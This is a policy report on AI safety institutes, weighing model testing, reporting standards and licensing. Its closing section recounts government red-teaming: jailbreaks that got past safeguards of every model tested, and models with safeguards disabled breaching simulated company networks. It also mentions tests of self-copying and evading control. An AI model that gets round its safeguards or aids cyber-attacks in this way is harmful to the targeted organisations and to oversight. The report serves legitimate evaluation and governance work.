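# Should AI safety institutes test models, set reporting standards or approve releases?

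## What AI safety institutes are and what they may do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the most capable AI models and usually tests them for dangers such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have since set up similar bodies, and the European Union has an AI Office that runs similar tests and also acts as a regulator. Most of these institutes have no power to make developers do anything, and people disagree about whether they should have some. An institute could continue to test particular models with the developer's consent, set general standards for what every developer must measure and report, or decide whether a model may be released. One concern in choosing among these roles is that oversight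 will deter research. Another is that a country with no leading models of its own will have little say in how they are overseen.

### Origins and names

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, at a summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. Sunak argued that a public body should test models because AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute the same month and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes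 in an international network.

By the end of 2025, the UK institute, the US institute and the international network of institutes had all dropped "safety" from their names. In February of that year, the UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Observers took this to mean that it would no longer work on biased algorithms or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role looked more or less the same as before. In December,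 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator.

The American body changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) describes the order's effects at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The body's new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST's page for the body is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with a second S in the abbreviation. NIST still lists some of the centre's work under the older abbreviation, CAISI, which is more convenient for referring to the body at any date.

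### What the institutes test

The institutes focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) starts from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, which refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition, the frontier moves with every important release, which makes it awkward to write into law.

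Legislators have often used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold. However, two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do.

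An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The AI Security Institute evaluates, among other things, how far a model can assist a cyber-attack, how well its safeguards hold against misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, testers must try many set-ups to find the one that brings out a model's full ability, because much of its performance depends on the software and tools around it. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

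Pre-deployment access lets testers use a model before the public can, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. This gives the developer a chance to fix the problems they find before anyone can exploit them. That is especially valuable for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Three jobs, in order of power

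The jobs an institute might do can be ranked by how much power they give it. A good way to place an institute on this scale is to ask what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate.

| Job | Who acts | What the developer must do | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | The institute's staff test a model to which the developer gives them access | Only what it has agreed to do | The institute goes without, or waits and tests the public version; the developer faces no penalty |
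| Reporting requirement | The developer supplies the facts; an authority or the public reads them | Disclose set facts about the model, its tests or its incidents, without waiting for permission to release | The authority can order disclosure or seek a penalty |
| Gatekeeping | An authority weighs the evidence and decides | Submit the evidence and hold the model back until the decision | The developer may not lawfully release the model |

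A general standard, meaning a rule or published practice that applies to every covered developer, is advisory until a law refers to it. It can serve at any of these levels. Testers can follow it as a common method, lawmakers can use it to specify what developers must report, and a licensing authority can use it to set the requirements a model must meet.

AISI has the most limited of the three roles this report considers. It tests models before and after launch, reports its findings to the developers and the government, and does not approve or ban releases. As of February 2026, it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access before release. Access is voluntary, and Politico reported in April 2024 that many developers had not given access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British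 and American institutes to work out common rules and procedures. If he was right, the lack of a common standard was hindering voluntary testing. Instead of legal power, AISI has close ties to ministers and to the companies, whose safety decisions it says it supports. When the government dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, it moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

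CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, also tests models by agreement with developers. NIST has tasked it with making these voluntary agreements, leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and helping industry write voluntary standards. In May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), which reported on NIST's announcement. CAISI doesn't need a developer's consent to assess a model with open weights, and it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

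Two other features of CAISI complicate its standing as a neutral tester. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and a foreign ministry may well consider this when reading a CAISI evaluation of an American model. In the autumn of 2026, the White House also drew the centre's officials closer to itself. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that critics of this arrangement fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings.

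The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, has much more power. The AI Act lets it enforce duties on any company that offers general-purpose models on the European market. It can demand documents and information, run its own evaluations, and require a company to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. In the most serious cases, the company may have to restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers go well beyond a reporting requirement, but a company doesn't need the Office's approval before it puts a model on the European market. So none of these three bodies decides in advance whether a frontier model can be released.

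### The first wave and its critics

The first AI safety institutes were deliberately set up without regulatory powers. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions and identified the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical bodies within government, with a mandate specifically for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The EU AI Office was set up at about the same time, but it regulates a whole market. Singapore and Canada had published too little to classify, and France gave more weight to innovation. The researchers left out a Chinese AI Safety Network, in which they saw little sign of government involvement.

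The first wave of institutes centred their work on evaluations, which fed three functions: research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly practical work on how to test models and make them safer. In the survey, standards work ranged from light guidance, as in Japan and the US, to the EU's practice of setting standards that feed into regulation. Cooperation meant connecting governments, companies and researchers, at home and abroad. An institute without legal powers could therefore still affect what companies did if they chose to follow its methods.

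Araujo and colleagues report three criticisms of the model. One was that the institutes specialised too narrowly, neglecting competitiveness and innovation as well as fairness and bias. The renamings of 2025 partly addressed the neglect of competitiveness and innovation, at least in America, but worsened the neglect of fairness and bias. Another criticism was that the institutes duplicated existing bodies, especially those that develop standards. This remains a fair question about CAISI, since IFP observes that much of its remit now overlaps with the AI work of NIST's own Information Technology Laboratory.

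The last complaint was that close relations with companies, though productive, might make the institutes less impartial. An institute that tests by agreement probably can't avoid this problem altogether, because the companies hold both the models and much of the expertise. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. That background may make her better at the job, but it also shows how few qualified people a government can choose from.

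Araujo and colleagues call their account a simplified snapshot, and parts of it are now out of date. They guessed that a second wave of institutes might focus on innovation and the benefits of AI as well as safety, which could appeal to developing countries. India's institute, which the government announced in January 2025, fits this guess fairly well. After consulting companies and universities, the government moved away from regulation and towards standards and identifying risks, with research on Indian data. The finding about the institutes' powers has held up better. Although AISI and CAISI have changed their names and their place in government has shifted, both still need developers' consent to access an unreleased model.

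### Money and staff

The British and American institutes, the two oldest, had unequal funding and staff from the start. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The British money was meant to last several years and the American money one year, so the difference in annual funding was smaller than the difference in totals.

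Britain has since added substantial funding. The government's spending review, which Mint's *AI oversight* dates to 2025, pledged £240 million for AISI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. On 24 October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

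CAISI's yearly allocation was still $10 million in November 2026, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The AP called CAISI a "tiny" division and noted that it had lost staff. IFP puts the figure for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million because it counts part of a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. For 2027, the President asked Congress for $27 million. That is close to the $26 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI would need at a bare minimum, for basic evaluations and baseline standards. CAISI would need up to $84 million to do everything in this area that the Trump administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

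IFP wants Congress to spend more, so its $84 million is an advocate's figure. It is also less independent of the British example than it seems. IFP notes that the figure is on a par with the budgets of peer organisations, but it had checked its staffing estimates against those same organisations, including AISI. The breakdown is more useful than the total. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running the evaluations and monitoring the field. On these figures, working out how to measure a dangerous ability costs more than testing for it. An institute that gave up testing to write standards would still have to pay for much of that development work or rely on someone else to do it.

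## The arguments for testing, for general standards and for approval before release

In February 2024, when the British institute was three months old, Marc Warner proposed that it do roughly this. Warner runs Faculty AI, a London company that the institute had hired to help test whether users could prompt models into breaking their safety rules. He told The Guardian that the institute should set standards for the rest of the world "rather than trying to do everything itself".

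### Standards that others can test to

Warner argued that developers release models faster than a single government body can examine them, so an institute that takes on all the testing will build up a backlog. He also argued that any number of testers can use a published standard at the same time. He concluded that the institute should write standards for practices such as red teaming, in which specialists imitate someone trying to misuse a model, and let companies and other governments do most of the testing.

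An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog would arise. Suppose an institute has five testing teams, and each team needs four weeks to test a model. Each team can test 13 models a year, so all five can test 65. If developers submit 80 models a year, 15 are still waiting at the end of the first year and 30 at the end of the second. A model submitted at that point waits about 24 weeks for testing to start, and by then its developer may have replaced it. A sixth team would raise the yearly total to 78, still fewer than the 80 submitted. If every model also needed a full retest after a major update, the original five teams could cover only 32 models a year.

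Suppose developers and contractors test all 80 models to a common standard, and the institute rechecks one in five. It then has 16 models to test, about a quarter of what its teams can handle.

The backlog depends heavily on how many models the institute thinks it must test. In the same month, AISI acknowledged that it could not test "all released models" and said it would concentrate on the most advanced. If the imaginary institute did the same and tested a dozen frontier models a year, it would use 48 of its 260 team-weeks and have no queue. Warner's premise is therefore persuasive for an institute with a broad remit but much less so for one that tests only frontier models. Even so, the Financial Times reported that month that large AI companies were pressing the British government to speed up its tests. If they were complaining about how long each test took, a standard wouldn't necessarily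 help.

The best reply to Warner is that people learn what a standard should measure by testing real models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called on governments to develop safety standards urgently, but noted that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed to put such standards into practice. Testing for dangerous abilities still relied heavily on the tester's judgement. Methods have improved since, but so have the models, and an institute that stopped testing would soon lose the experience it needs to revise its standards.

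Publishing a test also makes cheating easier. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, warned in *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on interviews with dozens of specialists, that developers could train a model on the questions evaluators would use, or choose the tests that made it look good. A safety institute could publish its method and keep the questions secret, but somebody trustworthy would then have to hold the questions and run the tests, which would bring part of the work back to the safety institute.

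NIST already combines the two jobs in another field. Since 2017 it has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) offers this as a model for testing frontier AI. The precedent is encouraging, but facial recognition is easier to test because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. There is no answer key for whether a chatbot has given a novice real help towards making a weapon.

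Warner's argument is strongest when applied to routine testing, once specialists have agreed on a method. It gives an institute little reason to stop the exploratory testing that produces such methods.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, doubts that developers would follow a voluntary standard. According to its paper *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, all three leading developers have weakened their own safety pledges or found ways around them in the past two years. Companies that weaken their own promises may well do the same with voluntary standards written by others. The group therefore wants Congress to make the rules enforceable, and on that view a general standard is not enough by itself.

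### Testing current models and requiring reports

The case for testing and reporting is that a developer knows more about its new model than anyone outside the company, and a government without that knowledge may regulate the wrong things or act too late. Voluntary tests can provide some of the information, and a reporting requirement can provide more, without delaying the release. On this view, governments should have both, even if they have not decided whether they need stronger powers.

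People who disagree about much else accept most of this. Anderljung and colleagues, who also set out a case for licensing, wanted regulators to have better information first, through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) took no position on how strict the rules should be, but they thought regulation's main task, at least for now, was to help the public and policymakers understand how large the risks are.

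Test results can also influence developers through their customers. Brookings argued that a voluntary testing body would give AI companies a financial reason to make their models more secure, because buyers could see how well each model controlled known risks. It cited a report by the security firm Enkrypt AI, which found that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material. The report had no legal force, but a business that read it could take extra precautions. Enkrypt is a private company, though, so the example is weak evidence that a government has to do the testing. Brookings' better argument for a public body is that only a government can bring all the relevant companies and researchers together to agree on what to measure.

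Reporting rules burden developers less than approval rules do, but they still have drawbacks. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a law may require something nobody knows how to do. For example, many proposals would require developers to put a hidden watermark in the text their models write, but specialists disagree about whether anyone can do this reliably. Government staff also need enough expertise to check what companies tell them. Guha and colleagues added that registration rules could slow down outside researchers, who are among the people most likely to discover what a model can do. Collecting sensitive details about frontier models also makes a government a target for spies, so Anderljung and colleagues advised governments to collect only what they clearly need.

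The Ada Lovelace Institute raised two larger objections to AISI's approach in May 2024. One was that AISI's findings might not be binding. Besides the gaps in voluntary access, AISI could usually only send prompts to the models it did receive, without seeing their training data. It also had no power to act if it found a serious problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing drugs by standards written by the drug company, and concluded that testing was only meaningful if the law also provided a power to refuse approval.

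That conclusion goes too far. A developer may fix a fault that testers point out, and a minister who has seen the results may decide that a new law is needed. But the objection is sound in the cases that matter most. A voluntary arrangement leaves the decision to the developer, even when delaying a dangerous model would lose it a lot of money. A reporting requirement would at least ensure that the government knew about the problem.

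The Ada Lovelace Institute's other objection was that safety is "not an inherent property that can be evaluated in a vacuum". People who test an engine or a drug know fairly well how customers will use it. But a model such as GPT-4 can power a homework helper or a tool for assessing benefit claims, and testers learn little about the harm either product might do by testing the model alone. Developers also keep changing their products after the test, and even a small change can override a safety feature. The institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test products in the settings where people use them. It also wanted the law to give AISI and those regulators access to models and training data, and the power to block unsafe releases. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that the government might therefore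 have to charge the industry for some of the cost.

These two objections are hard to combine. If testing a model on its own reveals little about harm, then a decision to block it because of that test has a weak basis too. The Ada Lovelace Institute can answer that regulators should approve products as well as models. This makes sense for a medical chatbot, because a regulator can identify the patients and doctors who use it. It makes less sense for the dangers that AISI concentrates on, because somebody who wants help making a biological weapon will choose for himself where to use the model, and no sector regulator will be watching him.

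For dangers of that kind, testers mostly need to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In 2023, non-scientist students at MIT spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues later found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Their comparison is not evidence about today's far more capable models, but it shows why a test of dangerous abilities needs a baseline.

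### Approval before release

Anderljung and colleagues published their case for licensing in July 2023. There were 24 authors, among them staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One of the lead authors was AISI's Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI. They presented licensing as one option among several, suited only to the riskiest models. In outline, the argument is:

1. A model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and may not notice.
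2. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release.
3. Other people can copy, steal or reproduce a model, and then nobody can control how it spreads.
4. Some of the harms would be so severe that punishing the developer afterwards would not be enough.
5. Therefore, if a model might have such abilities, the government should check it before the developer releases it widely, and perhaps before the developer trains it.

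They had some evidence for each of the first three premises. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers train it with more computation, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, had improved suddenly in several models. They acknowledged that other researchers dispute that these improvements were sudden. Users had also found that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step, which developers had not anticipated. People also kept finding prompts that got round models' safeguards against misuse. And after Meta let researchers apply for a copy of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week.

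The fourth premise separates licensing from ordinary enforcement. A regulator that can only impose fines has to wait for a company to break the rules. Governments step in earlier with aircraft and drugs, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that AI might eventually justify similar treatment. They considered licences for development as well as release, since thieves could steal a model before its release and a company might use it internally without ever releasing it. Development licences also have precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

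A licensing decision could fall between full approval and refusal. Under the white paper's proposed protocol, a developer could release a model freely if it posed no severe risk. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to monitor the model closely for a period such as twelve months. A model with some dangerous uses could be released with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. Only a model whose severe risks nobody could control would stay unreleased.

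The argument for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still add safeguards or switch it off after release, and a regulator with powers like those of the EU AI Office can order the developer to do so.

But the first premise also counts against relying on approval. If dangerous abilities can remain hidden until thousands of users have tried a model, some dangerous models will pass the test. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this and sensibly recommended repeating a lighter assessment regularly after release, for example every three months. Approval before release therefore cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

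Critics have also questioned whether there is a suitable test. Guha and colleagues noted that car crash tests work because they imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no particular task for a test to imitate. Developers also update models frequently, so an agency would have to decide when an update needed a new licence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found similar problems when they compared frontier AI with the products that America's drug regulator approves. The regulated product is hard to define, and too little is known about the possible harms to estimate their probabilities with confidence.

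An agency would need expert staff as well as a test. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the work by Guha and colleagues, estimated that setting up an agency and agreeing on criteria would take months, if not years. Anderljung and colleagues feared that an agency without enough expertise would depend on the companies it was supposed to regulate, and wanted governments to invest in standards and staff before considering licensing.

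Another concern is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, saw the lobbying for licences as an attempt at capture. A more recent critique, AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford the costs of approval much more easily than a start-up. Altman's support is a good reason to look closely at who would benefit, but it doesn't show that licensing is wrong, since a company that sincerely feared careless competitors would ask for the same thing. Anderljung and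 colleagues themselves listed capture, concentrated power and slower innovation as risks of their proposals, so the disagreement is largely about how serious these risks are. Evidence from other regulated industries can help to judge the risk to innovation.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that governments couldn't enforce licensing for long. Malicious developers would ignore it, and catching them would require more and more surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, would have cost less than $1 million to train. They concluded that licensing would gain governments "a few years" at most.

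This prediction needs to separate the cost of matching an old model from the cost of building the best one. The cost of matching an old model falls quickly, as Kapoor and Narayanan said. But a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, according to Anderljung and colleagues, and by 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing of hundreds of millions or billions. They counted only five to ten American firms that could build such systems. A government can keep track of ten firms, but it probably can't keep a particular ability scarce once it has become cheap, so the value of licensing depends on what people do with the delay. A few years might be enough to fix vulnerable software or improve defences against a new pathogen.

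Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies also depends on enforcement, since a law that nobody obeyed could hardly have that effect. The worst outcome would be partial compliance, in which responsible small developers gave up and irresponsible ones carried on.

In the United States, licensing would face legal obstacles too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation, and that an agency would need proper legal authority to act. The criteria for approval matter in practice as well as in law. In August, ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

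### When a gate is worth its cost

An example with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, the authority stops 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so about six of every seven models it stops are harmless.

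The gate wrongly holds back 9.8 harmless models for every 1.6 dangerous ones it stops. It is therefore worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as wrongly holding back a harmless one, before counting the cost of running the agency. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, the ratio of the two harms has to exceed *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*).

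The result is very sensitive to how common dangerous models are. The table changes only that number.

| Dangerous models per 100 | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | A dangerous release must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.1 wrongful holds |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 wrongful holds |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.95 | 24.9 wrongful holds |

Requiring approval therefore makes more sense for the few models that are likely to be dangerous than for every model on the market. This supports Anderljung and colleagues' advice to reserve licensing for the highest risks.

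A pandemic would do vastly more harm than delaying a chatbot, so supporters of licensing might say that even a ratio of 25 is easy to meet. But most dangerous releases might never lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as 10,000 wrongful holds, and each dangerous release had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected harm from a dangerous release would then equal the harm from ten wrongful holds. That would justify the gate if 2 models in 100 were dangerous, but not if only 1 in 200 were. Nobody knows the real values, although researchers have begun to measure some of the errors that tests make.

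The calculation also assumes that holding back a dangerous model prevents the harm. If a competitor releases something equally dangerous a few months later, the authority has only delayed the harm by those months. For every 100 models, an average of 0.4 dangerous ones would still be released with the government's approval. AEI warns that such certification can create a false sense of security.

An institute that tests models but cannot block their release makes the same errors as one that can, but they do less harm. When it wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer may have to answer questions or help with further tests, and customers can keep using the model. A test that is too unreliable to justify blocking releases may therefore still be reliable enough to help the government decide what to investigate.

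### Regulating developers instead of models

All of these proposals require somebody to decide which models the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the rules should apply to large developers rather than start with models. They would cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy after they wrote the paper.

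They mainly criticize the compute threshold. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, which performed better partly because it used more computation to reason after the user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Caputo (2025) likewise warned of serious consequences for rules that assume progress will keep coming from ever larger initial training runs.

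Even counting the computation is difficult. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and it isn't clear whether that computation should count. It also isn't clear how to count a training run that fails and has to start again. Companies could exploit these ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to investigate their training methods without making anyone safer.

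A law could instead apply to any model that turned out to have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a "quite perverse" reason not to look for those abilities. An approval system that relied on developers' own tests would have the same problem, because the company that searched hardest for dangers would have the most trouble getting its model approved. An institute that does its own testing has an advantage here because it depends less on developers to look for dangers.

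Rules for developers can also cover risks that have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine several models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory. If the comparison with banks is right, AI oversight should resemble bank regulation more than drug regulation.

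Their approach would also make updates easier to handle, because nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, and make an extra report before any decision that carried a serious risk.

The proposal doesn't specify how much power an institute should have. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could work with anything from basic transparency rules to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants receive. In between, a law might require developers to hire independent auditors or appoint a chief risk officer. AISI or CAISI could continue to test models under any of these arrangements, and the results would serve as a check on whether a company's own safety procedures worked.

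Companies might try to avoid the rules by dividing their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and because there are so few frontier firms that the attempt would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost only $5.6 million, according to Brookings. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, but it suggests that a spending threshold could miss a capable competitor. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They say strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between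 countries. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

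## What government tests of specific models have found

Most public evidence on how specific models perform in government tests comes from AISI. The institute began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then set models a series of hacking puzzles, and by 2026 was giving them whole simulated company networks to attack. It made the tests harder over time because the existing ones became too easy for each new generation of models.

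### Getting past safeguards

AISI had published detailed results for only two named models when Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* described its work. OpenAI's o1 posed cyber risks similar to those of the company's older GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, but its safeguards were less robust, and AISI found several ways round them.

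The institute had also tested 22 models that it did not name. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to defeat the models' safeguards and got more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model's safeguards failed at least once. If each harmful behaviour came from a single attempt, about one attempt in 29 worked. At that rate, the safeguards would have stopped casual misuse fairly well but not a persistent attacker.

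Newer models have had the same weakness. By mid-2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. Since every model's safeguards can eventually be broken, it is more useful to know how long that takes than whether it can be done. If the next version took six days, misuse would have become much harder, but both versions would still fail a pass-or-fail test.

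### Attacks on simulated networks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its test results six days after the announcement.

AISI first gave Claude Mythos Preview "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to retrieve a piece of data that a tester has hidden in a vulnerable computer system. Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges that AISI rated as expert level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73 per cent of the time.

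Each of those challenges tests a particular skill, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets AISI compare models that never reach the end.

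The range had no defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably get further.

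OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 in May, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable, because two models that each had a 45 per cent chance of success would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

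AISI's results from December 2026 are much clearer. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

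A model solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation the first time the institute used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more reliable than that on this simulation. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

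| Reported | Model | Range | Completed runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | None |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
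| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |

The attacks are also becoming faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

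AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows security features, which did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a real organisation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details.

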